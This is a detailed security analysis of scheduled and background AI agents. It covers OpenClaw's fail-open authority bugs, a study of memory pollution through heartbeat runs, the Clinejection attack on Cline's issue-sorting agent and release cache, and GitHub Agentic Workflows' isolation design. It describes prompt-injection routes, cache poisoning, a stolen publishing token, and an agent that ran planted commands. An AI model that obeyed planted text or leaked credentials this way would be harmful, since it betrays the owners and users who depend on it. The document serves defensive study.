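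| Missed command completions (CVE-2026-43578) | 2026.3.31 to before 2026.4.10 | Moderate, 6.0 | Critical, 9.1 |
| Missed webhook events (CVE-2026-43566) | 2026.4.7 to before 2026.4.14 | Moderate | Critical, 9.1 |

The gap comes from different assumptions about the attacker. The 6.0 score is for an attacker who already has some access and can alter data but not read it. VulnCheck assumes that the attacker needs no access and can both read and alter data. The GitHub entry for the webhook bug includes both sets of assumptions, one under each version of the scale.

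For webhooks, both views have some merit. OpenClaw accepts a webhook only with a secret token, so an attacker must have obtained the token to send one directly. But an authorised mail service could forward a stranger's words in a webhook, and that stranger would need no token. The score also depends on the version of the scale. NixOS's *CVE-2026-41329* lists the first bug at 9.9 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.0 under the newer version 4.0.

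CISA, the United States government's cybersecurity agency, recorded exploitation as "none" for both of the later bugs. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-43578 (GCVE-0-2026-43578)* (2026) dates the entry for the missed completions to 7 May 2026, and GCVE (2026) dates the one for webhooks to 5 May. CISA's entries reflect what it knew at the time, so there could have been an attack that nobody noticed. OSV's *CVE-2026-41329* (2026) has no exploitation entry for the first bug. CISA also rated the technical impact of the missed completions as total and the missed webhooks as partial, although VulnCheck had scored them the same.

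An attack through any of these bugs would also have needed the model to follow the planted text. The bugs increased what an attacker could do if the model followed it, but did not make the model more likely to do so.

### Why a list of exceptions fails open

A check fails open if it allows an action when something goes wrong or an unplanned case arises, and fails closed if it refuses. The owner downgrade failed open because a heartbeat began with the owner's authority and lost it only when the code recognised a reason to remove it. The CVE records list the second and third bugs under the standard category "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs".

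A list like this can go out of date when a programmer adds a new kind of event. Unless the programmer remembers to update the downgrade code, heartbeats that the new event wakes will keep the owner's authority. As with Hardy's compiler, code that was correct when written can become wrong because of a change made elsewhere.

The mistake is also hard to notice, because a heartbeat with too much authority completes its normal work and produces no error. Saltzer and Schroeder gave this reason in 1975 for basing access on permission rather than exclusion. A mistake in a permission system usually blocks someone who should have access, and that person complains, whereas one in an exclusion system can go unnoticed in normal use. The advisories credit security researchers with finding all three OpenClaw bugs, which fits this pattern.

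OpenClaw could reverse the default by starting every run without owner authority. The gateway would grant that authority only after matching a live message to the owner's account, so an event type that nobody had considered would start a run with low authority. This would break some useful features at first. For example, a heartbeat could no longer schedule a reminder for the owner. But the owner would notice the missing reminder, and the developers could then decide whether to let background runs schedule reminders.

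GCVE's *GHSA-WPG9-4G4V-F9RC* (2026) describes a bug in how version 2026.3.1 handled Discord voice conversations. The voice code started the agent without passing the owner flag, and the function it called treated a missing flag as true. Another person in the voice channel could therefore reach the `gateway` and `cron` tools. If the function had treated a missing flag as false, the same mistake would have locked the owner out of those tools by voice, which is annoying but harmless.

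According to the release notes in NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*, OpenClaw now uses the safer default for runs started by a paired device, keeping them at a reduced level of trust. Applying the same default to heartbeats would close the gaps that the three advisories describe. It would still be a configuration boundary, though, because the gateway would both run the agent and decide what the agent may do.

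### What other schedulers take away

Three other agent systems restrict a run because it is scheduled. They don't have to work out whether the event that triggered it was trustworthy, so they avoid the classification problem behind OpenClaw's second and third bugs. The amount of protection depends on which tools they remove.

Hermes Agent, a personal agent from the AI company Nous Research, starts a fresh session for each scheduled job. According to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, the job gets the normal tools, except that by default it cannot create, edit or remove scheduled jobs. The company says this prevents runaway loops in which jobs keep creating more jobs. Unless the owner has turned the scheduling tool back on, the restriction also stops the agent from using it to add a planted instruction to the schedule permanently. The nightly agent could still deploy if its normal tools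 included deployment.

Old text can still get into a fresh session, as it did when the web shop's release agent read the nightly summary. Hermes can insert one job's latest output into another's prompt, or give a job its own previous output so that it doesn't report the same news twice.

Hermes also has a mode that runs without the model, in which the scheduler runs a script and sends its output to the owner word for word. An instruction planted in the server log cannot redirect an ordinary script, because the script does not interpret the log as instructions. Hermes removes the credentials it manages, such as the keys for model providers, from the script's environment. The owner can pass in other credentials by name.

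The web shop could use this mode to count failed payments and post the number every night, but it would still need a model to find common complaints in the mailbox. The mode isn't completely separate from the model, because Hermes can write these scripts when the owner asks for one in chat. If an ordinary scheduled run can write to the scripts folder, an instruction planted in that run could change what a later job executes. The shop could prevent this by making the folder read-only for the agent.

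Lens Agents, a system for managing servers and cloud services, restricts scheduled tasks more. According to Lens' *Scheduled Operations*, a scheduled task cannot change the agent's settings, update the files that describe its role and its user, manage schedules, or delegate work to another agent. The stated purpose is to stop a task from altering the agent's configuration as a side effect.

The same task keeps its shell, its access to Amazon's cloud and GitHub, and `kubectl`, the command that controls applications on a Kubernetes cluster. Depending on which credentials the owner has connected, a scheduled task could delete a production service even though it cannot change the agent's reporting style. This may be reasonable for a product built to operate infrastructure, but it means scheduled runs can still take privileged actions. A scheduled task can also write to the agent's memory, so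 it can still affect later sessions despite the restrictions.

PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, filters the tools before it hands them to the agent and restores them when the run ends. By default, it removes only tools that create scheduled jobs and messaging tools that rely on a person to answer. A developer can block more tools, or supply an allow-list so that the agent receives only the tools on it.

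A developer who also wants to block the shell might set the deny-list to contain just the shell. PraisonAI then replaces its default list with the new one, so the run regains the tools for scheduling and interactive messaging without any warning. PraisonAI's documentation tells developers to merge the two lists, but the run will work normally if they forget, so this mistake also fails open.

PraisonAI also scans the prompt before sending it to the model. The built-in scanner looks for six phrasings common in planted instructions, so an attacker can evade it by wording the instruction differently. If the scanner crashes, PraisonAI stops the job. The scan covers only the user's message and any skills loaded for the run, so a nightly agent that fetches its mail after starting would read the messages without this check.

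The allow-list best suits the web shop's nightly agent, which needs only a few tools. If an engineer gave the agent a deploy tool a month later, the scheduled run would not receive it until someone added it to the list.

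## The heartbeat experiment: what a monitoring run leaves in memory

A scheduled run that can only read may still affect a later release if it shares memory with the session that performs the release. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with OpenClaw's heartbeat in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*. During background runs, they let agents read posts on a simulated social network that contained false recommendations but no hidden commands. They then asked the same agents for advice on the same subjects. Many of the agents repeated the false recommendations, sometimes in a new session.

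### From exposure to memory to behaviour

Zhang and colleagues describe a path from exposure to memory to behaviour. Exposure happens when the agent, during a heartbeat, reads something a stranger wrote. The gateway sends the heartbeat's prompt to the model as a user message in the owner's main session, so any email or forum post the agent then opens is still in the model's context when the owner next asks a question.

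The owner usually doesn't see this happen, because the chat window shows only the alerts the agent raises, not the heartbeat's prompt or tool calls. According to OpenClaw, the current default also sends no heartbeat messages to outside apps, so an owner who uses WhatsApp may not receive the alerts.

When the owner requests a web search, the answer is easier to check than a claim from background reading because it often comes with a link. The background claim can resurface days later without its source, as if it were part of the agent's prior knowledge. Zhang and colleagues call this "source laundering".

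The claim can persist in two kinds of memory. Short-term memory is the session's context, which lasts until a reset, typically daily or after a period without use. Long-term memory is a set of text files in the agent's workspace, including one for lasting knowledge and others for daily notes. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of OpenClaw, explains that the agent can rewrite its persistent files and that all of them enter the context when a session starts. The old notes are therefore still available after a reset clears the conversation. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) adds that these are plain files with no integrity check.

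The agent often writes these notes because the owner asks it to save what it has learned. Just before it condenses a long conversation, OpenClaw can also prompt the model to store anything worth keeping, even if the owner hasn't asked.

### A replica of a social network for agents

During a heartbeat, an agent can read email, team chat, news feeds, code repositories and social media. Zhang and colleagues chose social media for their test because an attacker can post once and wait for agents to come across it. Testing on Moltbook, a Reddit-style network used mostly by AI agents, would have exposed other people's agents to false information, so they built MissClaw, an isolated replica based on Moltbook's open-source code. They gave each run its own community and reset the platform between runs.

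The simulated attacker could control several accounts and even moderate a community, but had no access to the agent's prompt, software or memory files. The experiment used nine false claims in three domains:

- **Software security:** posts recommended versions of three real packages that had known security flaws. The agent later had to advise a team on which version to install.
- **Finance:** posts compared pairs of invented cryptocurrency services and favoured the one with a hidden weakness. The agent later had to choose between them.
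- **Academic references:** posts praised three papers that do not exist, giving plausible authors and venues. The agent later had to list the key papers on the topic.

The experiment used five OpenClaw agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with the same tools. They differed only in a personality file, which made each one bold, cheerful, curious, wise or skeptical. The same model judged the answers, counting an attack as successful if the agent recommended the harmful option without mentioning the risk, or cited the invented paper. The researchers checked a sample of these judgements by hand.

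### Advice in the same session

In the first study, a heartbeat directed the agent to one false post, and the related question followed immediately in the same session. The researchers varied whether a moderator or an ordinary user had written the post, and whether the comments all agreed with it or at least one expressed doubt.

Agreement in the comments mattered more than the poster's status. One doubtful comment sharply reduced the effect even when a moderator had written the post, and an ordinary user's post still misled many agents if all the comments agreed with it. This favours attackers because opening several accounts is easier than becoming a moderator.

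The study's highest overall rate of following the false post was 61 per cent, for the bold agent when a moderator had written the post and all the comments agreed. The skeptical agent, whose personality file told it to ask for sources, followed the false post 17 per cent of the time. The average across all five agents was about 47 per cent.

Giving the agents web search when they answered lowered that average only to about 44 per cent. Some chose not to search, and others searched but still trusted the post.

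### Advice in a later session

The second study tested whether the false claim could outlast the conversation. After the heartbeat, the researchers gave the agent unrelated tasks, asked it to save its memory, and ended the session. They then asked the question in a new session without mentioning the forum. The save requests didn't mention the false post, and ranged from a casual "oh and jot down anything interesting from today" to an explicit request to review the whole session and save useful findings to the main memory file.

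A third study made the exposure more realistic. The agent browsed a community of 20 posts, only one of them false, while new harmless posts kept arriving. OpenClaw also trimmed old tool results, as it normally does. The table shows how often the false claim reached long-term memory and how often the agent followed it later, without web search.

| Request before the session ended | One post: saved | One post: followed later | 1 in 20: saved | 1 in 20: followed later |
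|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Explicit request naming the memory file | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The top row is the baseline. When the agents had saved nothing, they never chose the harmful option in the new session, so the saved notes very likely caused the later errors.

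The often-quoted rates of 91 and 76 per cent occurred only with the strongest save request and a heartbeat that read only the false post. When the false post appeared among ordinary posts, the same request led to a save in 29 per cent of runs and bad advice in 18 per cent. These lower figures are a better guide to everyday browsing, although an attacker could publish more than one post. The percentages appear to come from 45 runs per row, so small differences mean little. In the third study, for example, the polite request led to saves in eight runs and the direct instruction in six.

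Web search helped more here than in the first study. With the strongest request and a single post, it reduced the rate of bad advice from 76 to 42 per cent. In finance the rate fell from 73 to 20 per cent, perhaps because the agents could not find the invented services. In software it fell only from 80 to 60 per cent, even though public security advisories listed the flaws.

### Why a filter for instructions would miss this

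The software posts look the same as honest advice from one engineer to another. In a typical post, the writer says that a team has installed a version and that its tests passed, and recommends that others use it too.

PraisonAI's scanner, which looks for phrasings common in planted instructions, would probably find nothing to block in the post. Telling the model to treat the post as data and ignore any instructions in it would not help much either, because the post can do harm if the agent simply believes it. A filter could stop the post only by checking whether the version it recommends is safe.

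### A release based on a stranger's advice

Suppose the web shop's owner uses OpenClaw, whose heartbeat checks the inbox and a developer forum. On Tuesday it reads a thread in which several accounts recommend a particular version of the library that handles customer logins. That version has a flaw that lets attackers bypass a signature check, and the next version fixes it. Nothing in the thread needs the owner's attention, so the owner sees no message.

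On Wednesday the owner asks the agent to save everything important. The agent writes a note that this version is stable in production but doesn't record where it read that. The following week, an engineer opens a new session and asks the agent to upgrade the login library and release the shop's software. The agent installs the flawed version, the tests pass, and the engineer approves the release.

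The heartbeat never called a privileged tool, and it could have run without the deploy tool or key. An authorized person started the release. All the controls on who may deploy worked, but a stranger still chose part of what the shop deployed.

Zhang and colleagues asked the agents only for advice, so the experiment did not measure the last step. But an agent that recommends a flawed version could easily install it when asked to do the upgrade itself.

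The shop could catch this particular error without relying on the agent's memory by having its release system check every library against a public list of known flaws. That check would not help if the false note concerned a supplier's bank details or the choice of a payment service, for which there may be no public list.

### Pruning heartbeats and isolating them

On 16 February 2026, an OpenClaw developer or user proposed deleting from the session transcript any heartbeat that reported nothing. This would break the path from exposure to short-term memory for those heartbeats, because the stranger's post would no longer be in the conversation at the time of the owner's next question or the next save request. Heartbeats that raised an alert would stay, as would anything the agent had already written to a file.

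Zhang and colleagues report that a later update introduced this pruning, but they tested an earlier version and did not measure its effect. OpenClaw still warns that the transcript can contain heartbeat turns that the web chat hides, so an owner can't tell from a clean chat window that the text is gone. Removing the turns would also make it harder to trace where a bad note came from.

Running the heartbeat in its own session is a more thorough solution than pruning, because it should also cover heartbeats that raise an alert. George Zhang (2026) added this money-saving option in *Heartbeat*, a code change dated 14 March, by reusing the mechanism for isolated scheduled jobs.

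Isolating the heartbeat would probably have prevented the later errors in the experiment's scenario too, because the agents saved nothing until someone asked them to, and the main session would have contained no false post to save. This would not hold if the isolated heartbeat wrote to the memory files itself. OpenClaw's sample heartbeat checklist includes an instruction to write down what is missing when a task is blocked, so some heartbeats will write notes without a new request.

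Another setting makes the checklist the only workspace file in a heartbeat's context. This can stop an old false note from influencing the heartbeat, but the heartbeat can still write a new one. To keep a new false note from reaching the release session, the shop would have to remove the heartbeat's write access to the memory files that session loads.

OpenClaw also lets an owner restrict heartbeats to one of several agents. The shop could have one agent monitor the inbox and another handle releases, each with its own memory files. A false note would then stay with the monitoring agent unless someone copied it across or the release agent could read the other's work.

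The software that separates sessions can fail. OSV's *CVE-2026-35636* (2026) describes a bug in versions 2026.3.11 to 2026.3.24 that let a sandboxed session access its parent session or others started by the same parent. Upgrades can also change defaults. In September 2026, OpenClaw warned owners who run several agents on one gateway that agents with session tools could now read and search other agents' conversations unless the owners had set the relevant options. After that upgrade, a release agent with those tools might be able to find the forum thread in the monitoring agent's history.

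### Labelling what the agent remembers

Source labels address a later step, between memory and behaviour. The agent can keep the forum's claim, but the note records its source, and the agent treats the claim accordingly. OpenClaw took a step in this direction when it added "provenance views" to its memory in version 2026.4.29, according to changelogs-info (2026). A view can help an owner trace a suspicious note, but displaying the source does not by itself stop the model from relying on the note.

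Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter design in *ZoneClaw*. Their system divides memory into a fixed policy written by the user, trusted notes, and untrusted notes, which record claims with their sources. One process reads outside material and can write only untrusted notes. Another moves a claim into the trusted notes only if the policy and the existing trusted notes support it. The processes that plan and carry out the user's tasks never see the untrusted notes.

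This is the closest test of the problem on newer models, though it does not replicate MissClaw. The attacks used email, chat, a forum and a marketplace. Some planted a false routine, such as copying messages to an extra recipient. Such a routine is closer to an instruction than Zhang's posts were. Other attacks got the agent to rely on a source the attacker preferred.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no defence, the attacks succeeded in 50 of 60 trials when a user's request had led the agent to the material, and in 47 of 60 when a scheduled run had. Across four models, they succeeded in 372 of 480 trials without a defence and in 6 of 480 with ZoneClaw. The agents still completed the user's task in 458 of the 480 trials with ZoneClaw. In the Sonnet trials, the false claim nearly always remained in untrusted memory but never moved into trusted memory.

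The result supports labelling, provided the software enforces the labels. When Ma and colleagues kept the separate zones but copied every claim into trusted memory without review, 34 of 60 attacks succeeded. However, they tested their own defence, and none of their four scenarios involved a flawed software version. In a separate check, the reviewing process approved harmless facts in all 30 trials and rejected a planted procedure in all 30 others. A false statement that a library is stable resembles those harmless facts more than the procedure, so it might be harder to reject. ZoneClaw enforces the separation between zones through each process's context and tool list, so the separation is a configuration boundary.

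Their preliminary test suggests that explicit instructions are a simpler precaution. A writing convention planted in memory affected 14 of 30 tasks, but none when the user's instruction overrode it. If an engineer looks up the safe version of the login library and names it in the request, the agent has much less need to rely on its memory.

### Later versions of OpenClaw

Zhang and colleagues tested the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026, which predates both the pruning and the isolated heartbeat. Their exact rates may not apply to current software or to models other than Claude Haiku 4.5, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the MissClaw experiment on a later version. The replica also lacked the moderation and constant activity of a live network, which might bury a false post or expose it. But the posts were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted them to a particular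 agent might do better.

OpenClaw's documentation from July 2026 still listed the shared session that the experiment relied on as the default. Repeating the experiment with isolated heartbeats would be especially useful for the web shop if the new run also recorded every change to the memory files, since that would show how often a background run saves a stranger's claim without anyone asking.

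## Cline: an issue-sorting agent and a release job that shared a cache

In the heartbeat experiment, a false claim passed from one run to another through an agent's memory files. Automated build jobs also share storage, and each job runs code that earlier jobs left there. In February 2026, an intruder used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. The theft probably began with a different AI agent that the Cline team had set up to sort bug reports. That agent held no publishing credentials.

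### Two jobs in one repository

Cline's developers keep its code on GitHub and use GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs automatically on a timer or when something happens in a repository. On 21 December 2025, they added a job that started Anthropic's Claude whenever someone opened an issue, which is a public bug report or request. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), the settings let any GitHub user start this job and gave Claude a shell. The job also copied the issue's title into the prompt, so a stranger could write part of the instructions for an agent that could run any command on its machine.

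The team had allowed the job to read the GitHub repository and write to issues, but not to push code, and had given it none of the publishing credentials.

A separate job built and published a nightly version of Cline at about 2:00 UTC. It held credentials for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute extensions for code editors, and for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, which distributes Cline's command-line program.

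The two jobs had different triggers, tasks and credentials. An engineer comparing them on those points could reasonably have concluded that an instruction planted in an issue would never affect a release.

### What the cache let through

Software like Cline depends on many packages by other developers. To avoid downloading them for every build, a job can save them in a cache on GitHub for later jobs to restore. GitHub's *Dependency caching* explains that a job's branch determines which caches it can use, regardless of the job's purpose. GitHub restores the cached files unchanged and advises developers to treat them as untrusted input.

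Both of Cline's jobs ran on the default branch and shared a cache. Security researcher Adnan Khan explained in *Clinejection* (2026) that someone who controlled the issue-sorting agent could leave altered packages in that cache. The nightly release job would later restore the packages and run their code on a machine that had the publishing credentials. The release job was an ordinary script, so the attacker needed to mislead a model only once, to gain control of the issue-sorting agent.

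GitHub does not let a job overwrite a cache entry, and the issue-sorting job had no permission to delete one. But in November 2025, a month before Cline added the agent, GitHub changed how quickly it clears old entries from a full cache. Khan says this made it much easier to remove a genuine entry and put a false one in its place.

### Nightly credentials that worked for production

The nightly job's credentials could also publish the regular versions that most people use. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX issue tokens to a publisher, and one publisher owned both the regular and the nightly extension. npm can restrict a token to a single package, but Cline released its nightly and regular command-line versions under the same package name.

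Cline told Khan that its production release process required a maintainer's approval. The production job also did not use the cache. But anyone with a token from the nightly job could bypass both precautions by publishing a new version directly to npm. The approval rule applied only to Cline's process on GitHub, so the design lacked complete mediation.

The shared credentials put far more people at risk than just the nightly version's users. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs, and code editors can update extensions automatically.

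### What Khan demonstrated and what the intruder did

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately |
| 31 January to 3 February | Several nightly runs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials |
| 10 February | Someone writes anonymously to Khan, claiming to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials |
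| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February | The intruder publishes cline@2.3.0 with an old npm token |

Khan tested the first step on his own copy of the repository and did not attack Cline's real one. Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline was using, ran the planted command in every attempt. Khan based the rest of his case, from the cache to the nightly job and its credentials, on the two jobs' published configuration and his earlier use of the same cache technique on other projects.

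Less is known about how the intruder got in. Khan noticed that the failed nightly runs showed a rare fault typical of a tampered cache, so someone had probably reached the nightly job by early February. He thought the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious entry point but said the actual one was unclear. Rizwan confirms that the intruder used a compromised npm token and explains the flaw that exposed it, but does not trace the token's theft to a particular issue.

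Some later accounts, such as Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), state as fact that the intruder exploited the same flaw. This is the most likely explanation, given the tampering and the npm token held by the nightly job. But it remains an inference, and nobody appears to have published logs that would settle it.

According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the intruder published version 2.3.0 at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. Apart from the version number, the only change was an added line that installed OpenClaw, the personal agent discussed earlier, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later, about eight hours after it appeared.

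*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, an article by Likhith (2026) for the security company StepSecurity, puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. The number of people affected may well be smaller, since automated build systems also download packages.

The advisory rates the severity as low, and Rizwan writes that OpenClaw is legitimate software and poses no security risk. Likhith disagrees because OpenClaw can run commands and read files on the machine. That objection is fair, particularly because the versions available in February still had the first of the three authority bugs described earlier. But neither account reports that the intruder used OpenClaw to get into anyone's machine.

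The low rating also reflects what the intruder chose to publish. The same token would have worked for a version that stole passwords.

### Removing the agent and separating the caches

Cline removed the agent on 9 February, 39 days after Khan's private report. Khan had also sent emails and a direct message to the company's chief executive in the meantime, and Cline later called its slow response unacceptable. Acting in the first days of January would have closed the likely route before the suspicious failures began. By the time Cline removed the agent, the intruder probably already had the token, so the removal came too late to prevent the theft.

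Rizwan writes that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. Khan had similarly suggested limiting the agent to reading files and making the few GitHub calls that sorting requires. GitHub Agentic Workflows, covered in the next section, performs writes in a separate job.

Removing the agent does not make a shared cache safe, because strangers may be able to influence the project's other jobs. TanStack, a group of widely used JavaScript libraries, suffered a similar attack in May 2026 that did not depend on an AI agent. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker opened a pull request, and an unsafe job ran the proposed code with access to the shared cache. The release job later restored the altered files from the cache. Within six minutes, the attacker had published 84 malicious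 versions of 42 packages.

Cline's second fix was to stop using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. This would have blocked the route from the agent to the nightly job even if the agent had stayed in place, and it adds only a few minutes to each release build. npm now turns caching off in its example release job, with a comment that release builds should never use it.

GitHub has since stopped jobs that outsiders can trigger from writing to the default branch's cache, though they can still read it (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This change should cover a job like Cline's, which started when anyone opened an issue.

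Scheduled jobs keep their write access, however, because only a timer starts them. If the web shop ran its nightly agent on GitHub Actions, in the same repository as its release job, the agent would read strangers' email and could still write to the cache. Like OpenClaw's owner downgrade, GitHub's rule doesn't depend on what a job reads after it starts, so the shop would still need to turn off caching for its releases.

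Jobs can also pass each other artefacts, which are files such as a finished build. GitHub's change applies only to caches, so a release job is still exposed if it publishes a file built by a less trusted job.

### Splitting and revoking the credentials

Khan recommended publishing nightly builds under separate names and from a separate account. An intruder could still have stolen the nightly job's token, but could have used it only against people who had chosen the nightly version. Rizwan does not list this separation among the changes Cline had completed, though he writes that the company is reviewing all its automation credentials.

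Revoking all the exposed tokens would have prevented the release on 17 February, even after the theft. On 9 February, Cline replaced its tokens for the two extension registries, and its later audit found no unauthorised releases there. But someone deleted the wrong npm token. According to Rizwan, the team then checked npm's management page for the organisation and saw no active tokens, because the page did not list the exposed one.

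The anonymous email of 10 February, which claimed that the credentials still worked, gave Cline another chance to catch the mistake. Khan forwarded the claim, and Cline replied the next day that every old token was invalid. The intruder used the exposed token six days later.

After replacing a credential, Cline now tests the old one directly or matches its fingerprint before considering it revoked, which is more reliable than checking a list.

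An expiry date helps less. GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) set a maximum lifetime of 90 days for npm tokens that can publish, but if the token was stolen during the failed nightly runs, the intruder needed it for a couple of weeks at most.

### A publishing identity that lasts for one job

A stored token works for anyone who has a copy. Trusted publishing, which npm made generally available in July 2025, replaces it with a short-lived credential. Trusted publishing uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. When a release job runs, GitHub signs a statement that identifies the repository and the job. npm compares the statement with what the maintainers have registered and, if they match, allows the job to publish.

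The TanStack attack showed that these credentials can still be abused, although GitHub (2025) claimed at the launch that they "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". The attacker's code was already running inside the release job, where it could obtain a valid credential and publish immediately, without stealing an npm token. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* records that npm accepted the malicious versions as coming from TanStack's legitimate trusted publisher.

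A short-lived credential would have expired long before 17 February, so the intruder could not have used it then. But anyone who controlled the nightly job could still have published a bad version while it ran.

Accounts differ on how far Cline had adopted trusted publishing before the incident. Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases of the package had used it, while Rizwan describes it as a fix made afterward. Both can be largely right if Cline was using trusted publishing while an older token remained valid. npm accepts both methods unless the maintainers disallow tokens in the settings, so a stolen token can remain usable after a package adopts trusted publishing.

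StepSecurity's monitor flagged version 2.3.0 within 14 minutes, helped by the unusual way the release was published. It came from a user account and lacked the signed record of origin that npm adds to packages from trusted publishing. TanStack's malicious versions came from the usual publisher, so a check for that anomaly would have missed them. Outside researchers found them in about 20 minutes, but TanStack admitted that detection could have taken much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests.

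npm is also phasing out the kind of token that lets automated jobs skip two-factor authentication, in which a person confirms an action with a second proof of identity. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced in July that these tokens can no longer change accounts, maintainers or package settings. In a planned second step, reported by The Hacker News (2026), they will also lose the power to publish directly. The security company Akeyless dates that step to January 2027. Until then, a project that still allows such tokens could suffer the same kind of theft as Cline.

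### Having a person approve the release

Trusted publishing confirms which job sent a package, but not that anyone wanted it released. To address this, npm made a second feature, staged publishing, generally available in May 2026. A job uploads the finished package to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends limiting a project's trusted publishers to staging, so that npm rejects those jobs if they try to publish directly.

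The job cannot approve its own upload, since npm does not accept OIDC credentials for approvals. This is a hard boundary because npm enforces it on its own servers and requires proof the job does not have. Someone who took over Cline's nightly job could still have queued a bad version, but a maintainer would have had to approve it before release.

The maintainer might still approve it. A version that nobody had planned, like Cline's 2.3.0, would look suspicious in the queue. TanStack's case would have been harder to spot, because its release job ran after maintainers had merged ordinary changes, so they might well have been expecting new versions. Reviewers can download and inspect a staged package, and since September 2026 npm has kept the approval button disabled until its malware scan finishes. But a scan might have missed the Cline release, because all it added was a step that installed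 a legitimate program.

npm is also introducing batch approval, which lets a maintainer release up to 100 versions with one two-factor check. A batch can include only one version of each package, so TanStack's 84 malicious versions could have gone out in two batches. This is convenient for projects with many packages, but it makes it easier to approve them without looking closely.

According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a project can add an earlier check by storing its credentials in a protected environment and withholding them from a job until a designated reviewer approves. One approval is enough, and a project can stop people from approving jobs they started. By default, administrators can bypass the approval requirement.

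This check would have been weaker against a tampered cache, because the reviewer approves the job before it restores the cache and builds the package. A maintainer could have approved an ordinary nightly run and given the credentials to altered code. With staged publishing, the maintainer approves the finished package, and so at least has a chance to find the alteration.

Staged publishing protects a package only if every other way to publish it is closed. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that a package can now have several trusted publishers, such as one for nightly builds and one for regular releases, but that they "never restrict one another". If the regular job can only stage a package but the nightly job can publish directly, an intruder in the nightly job can publish without approval. Trusted publishers set up before 20 May 2026 can also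 still publish directly unless a maintainer has since restricted or replaced them.

For full protection, the maintainers would have to limit every trusted publisher to staging and disallow tokens. A nightly version would then wait in the queue until someone was available to approve it.

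## GitHub Agentic Workflows: a read-only agent and a separate job that writes

Cline's issue-sorting agent had no publishing credentials, but it had a shell on an ordinary build machine and could leave files for a job with more permissions. In 2026, GitHub launched GitHub Agentic Workflows, which also runs agents in GitHub Actions but which GitHub designed on the assumption that a stranger may gain control of the agent. The agent can read a repository but cannot change it. To open an issue or propose new code, it records a request and exits. A separate job then checks the request and carries it out.

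This design suits scheduled runs because the owner decides in advance which kinds of request the second job will accept, so nobody has to be present to refuse a bad one. A permitted request can still do harm. In July 2026, researchers got an agent to publish the contents of a private repository in an ordinary comment.

### From a Markdown file to a compiled job

The owner describes a workflow in a Markdown file. The settings at the top, called the frontmatter, specify when the run starts, what the agent may read, which internet domains it can reach and which changes it may request. The rest of the file is the prompt. A compiler turns the settings into a longer file, the lock file, which GitHub Actions runs.

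Suppose the web shop moves its nightly summary to this system and keeps it in a private repository. The frontmatter might include:

```yaml
on:
  schedule:
    - cron: "0 2 * * *"
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
network:
  allowed: [defaults]
safe-outputs:
  create-issue:
    title-prefix: "[nightly] "
    max: 1
  create-pull-request:
    draft: true
    max: 1
    protected-files: fallback-to-issue
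```

A timer starts the run at two o'clock. The agent may request one issue for the summary and one draft pull request, in case it finds a simple bug causing the failed payments. The shop would also need to connect the agent to its support mailbox, which this example leaves out.

According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler checks that the settings are valid and rejects expressions that contain secrets. It also ties each third-party component to one commit, so someone who later takes over the component's project cannot add new code to the nightly run. In strict mode, the default, the compiler will not give the agent write permissions.

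### Keeping keys out of the agent's container

In an ordinary GitHub Actions job, every process can see the same files and environment variables. GitHub's *Under the hood*, a post from March 2026, warns that a prompt-injected agent with shell access could search these for keys and post them in a public issue. Microsoft (2026) described a similar weakness in Anthropic's Claude Code Action, where an attacker who influenced the agent might steer it towards sensitive files on the build machine.

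GitHub therefore runs the agent in its own container and uses three trusted containers to control what it can reach:

- The firewall lets the agent contact only the domains on the owner's list.
- The gateway starts the agent's tools and holds their keys. These tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software.
- The API proxy holds the key for the language model and forwards the agent's requests to it.

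Like a sealed tool, the proxy prevents code from stealing the model key but not from using it. GitHub warns owners not to rely on the proxy to distinguish the agent from other code running in the same container. A malicious program there could presumably send requests to the model at the shop's expense.

It is also hard to keep every secret out of the container. Coding agents need the compilers and other programs installed on the machine, so GitHub gives the container a read-only view of the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. The agent could still read a key in a folder left uncovered. Owners can also pass credentials to the agent's tools or to extra steps in the job, and GitHub advises them to review those routes carefully.

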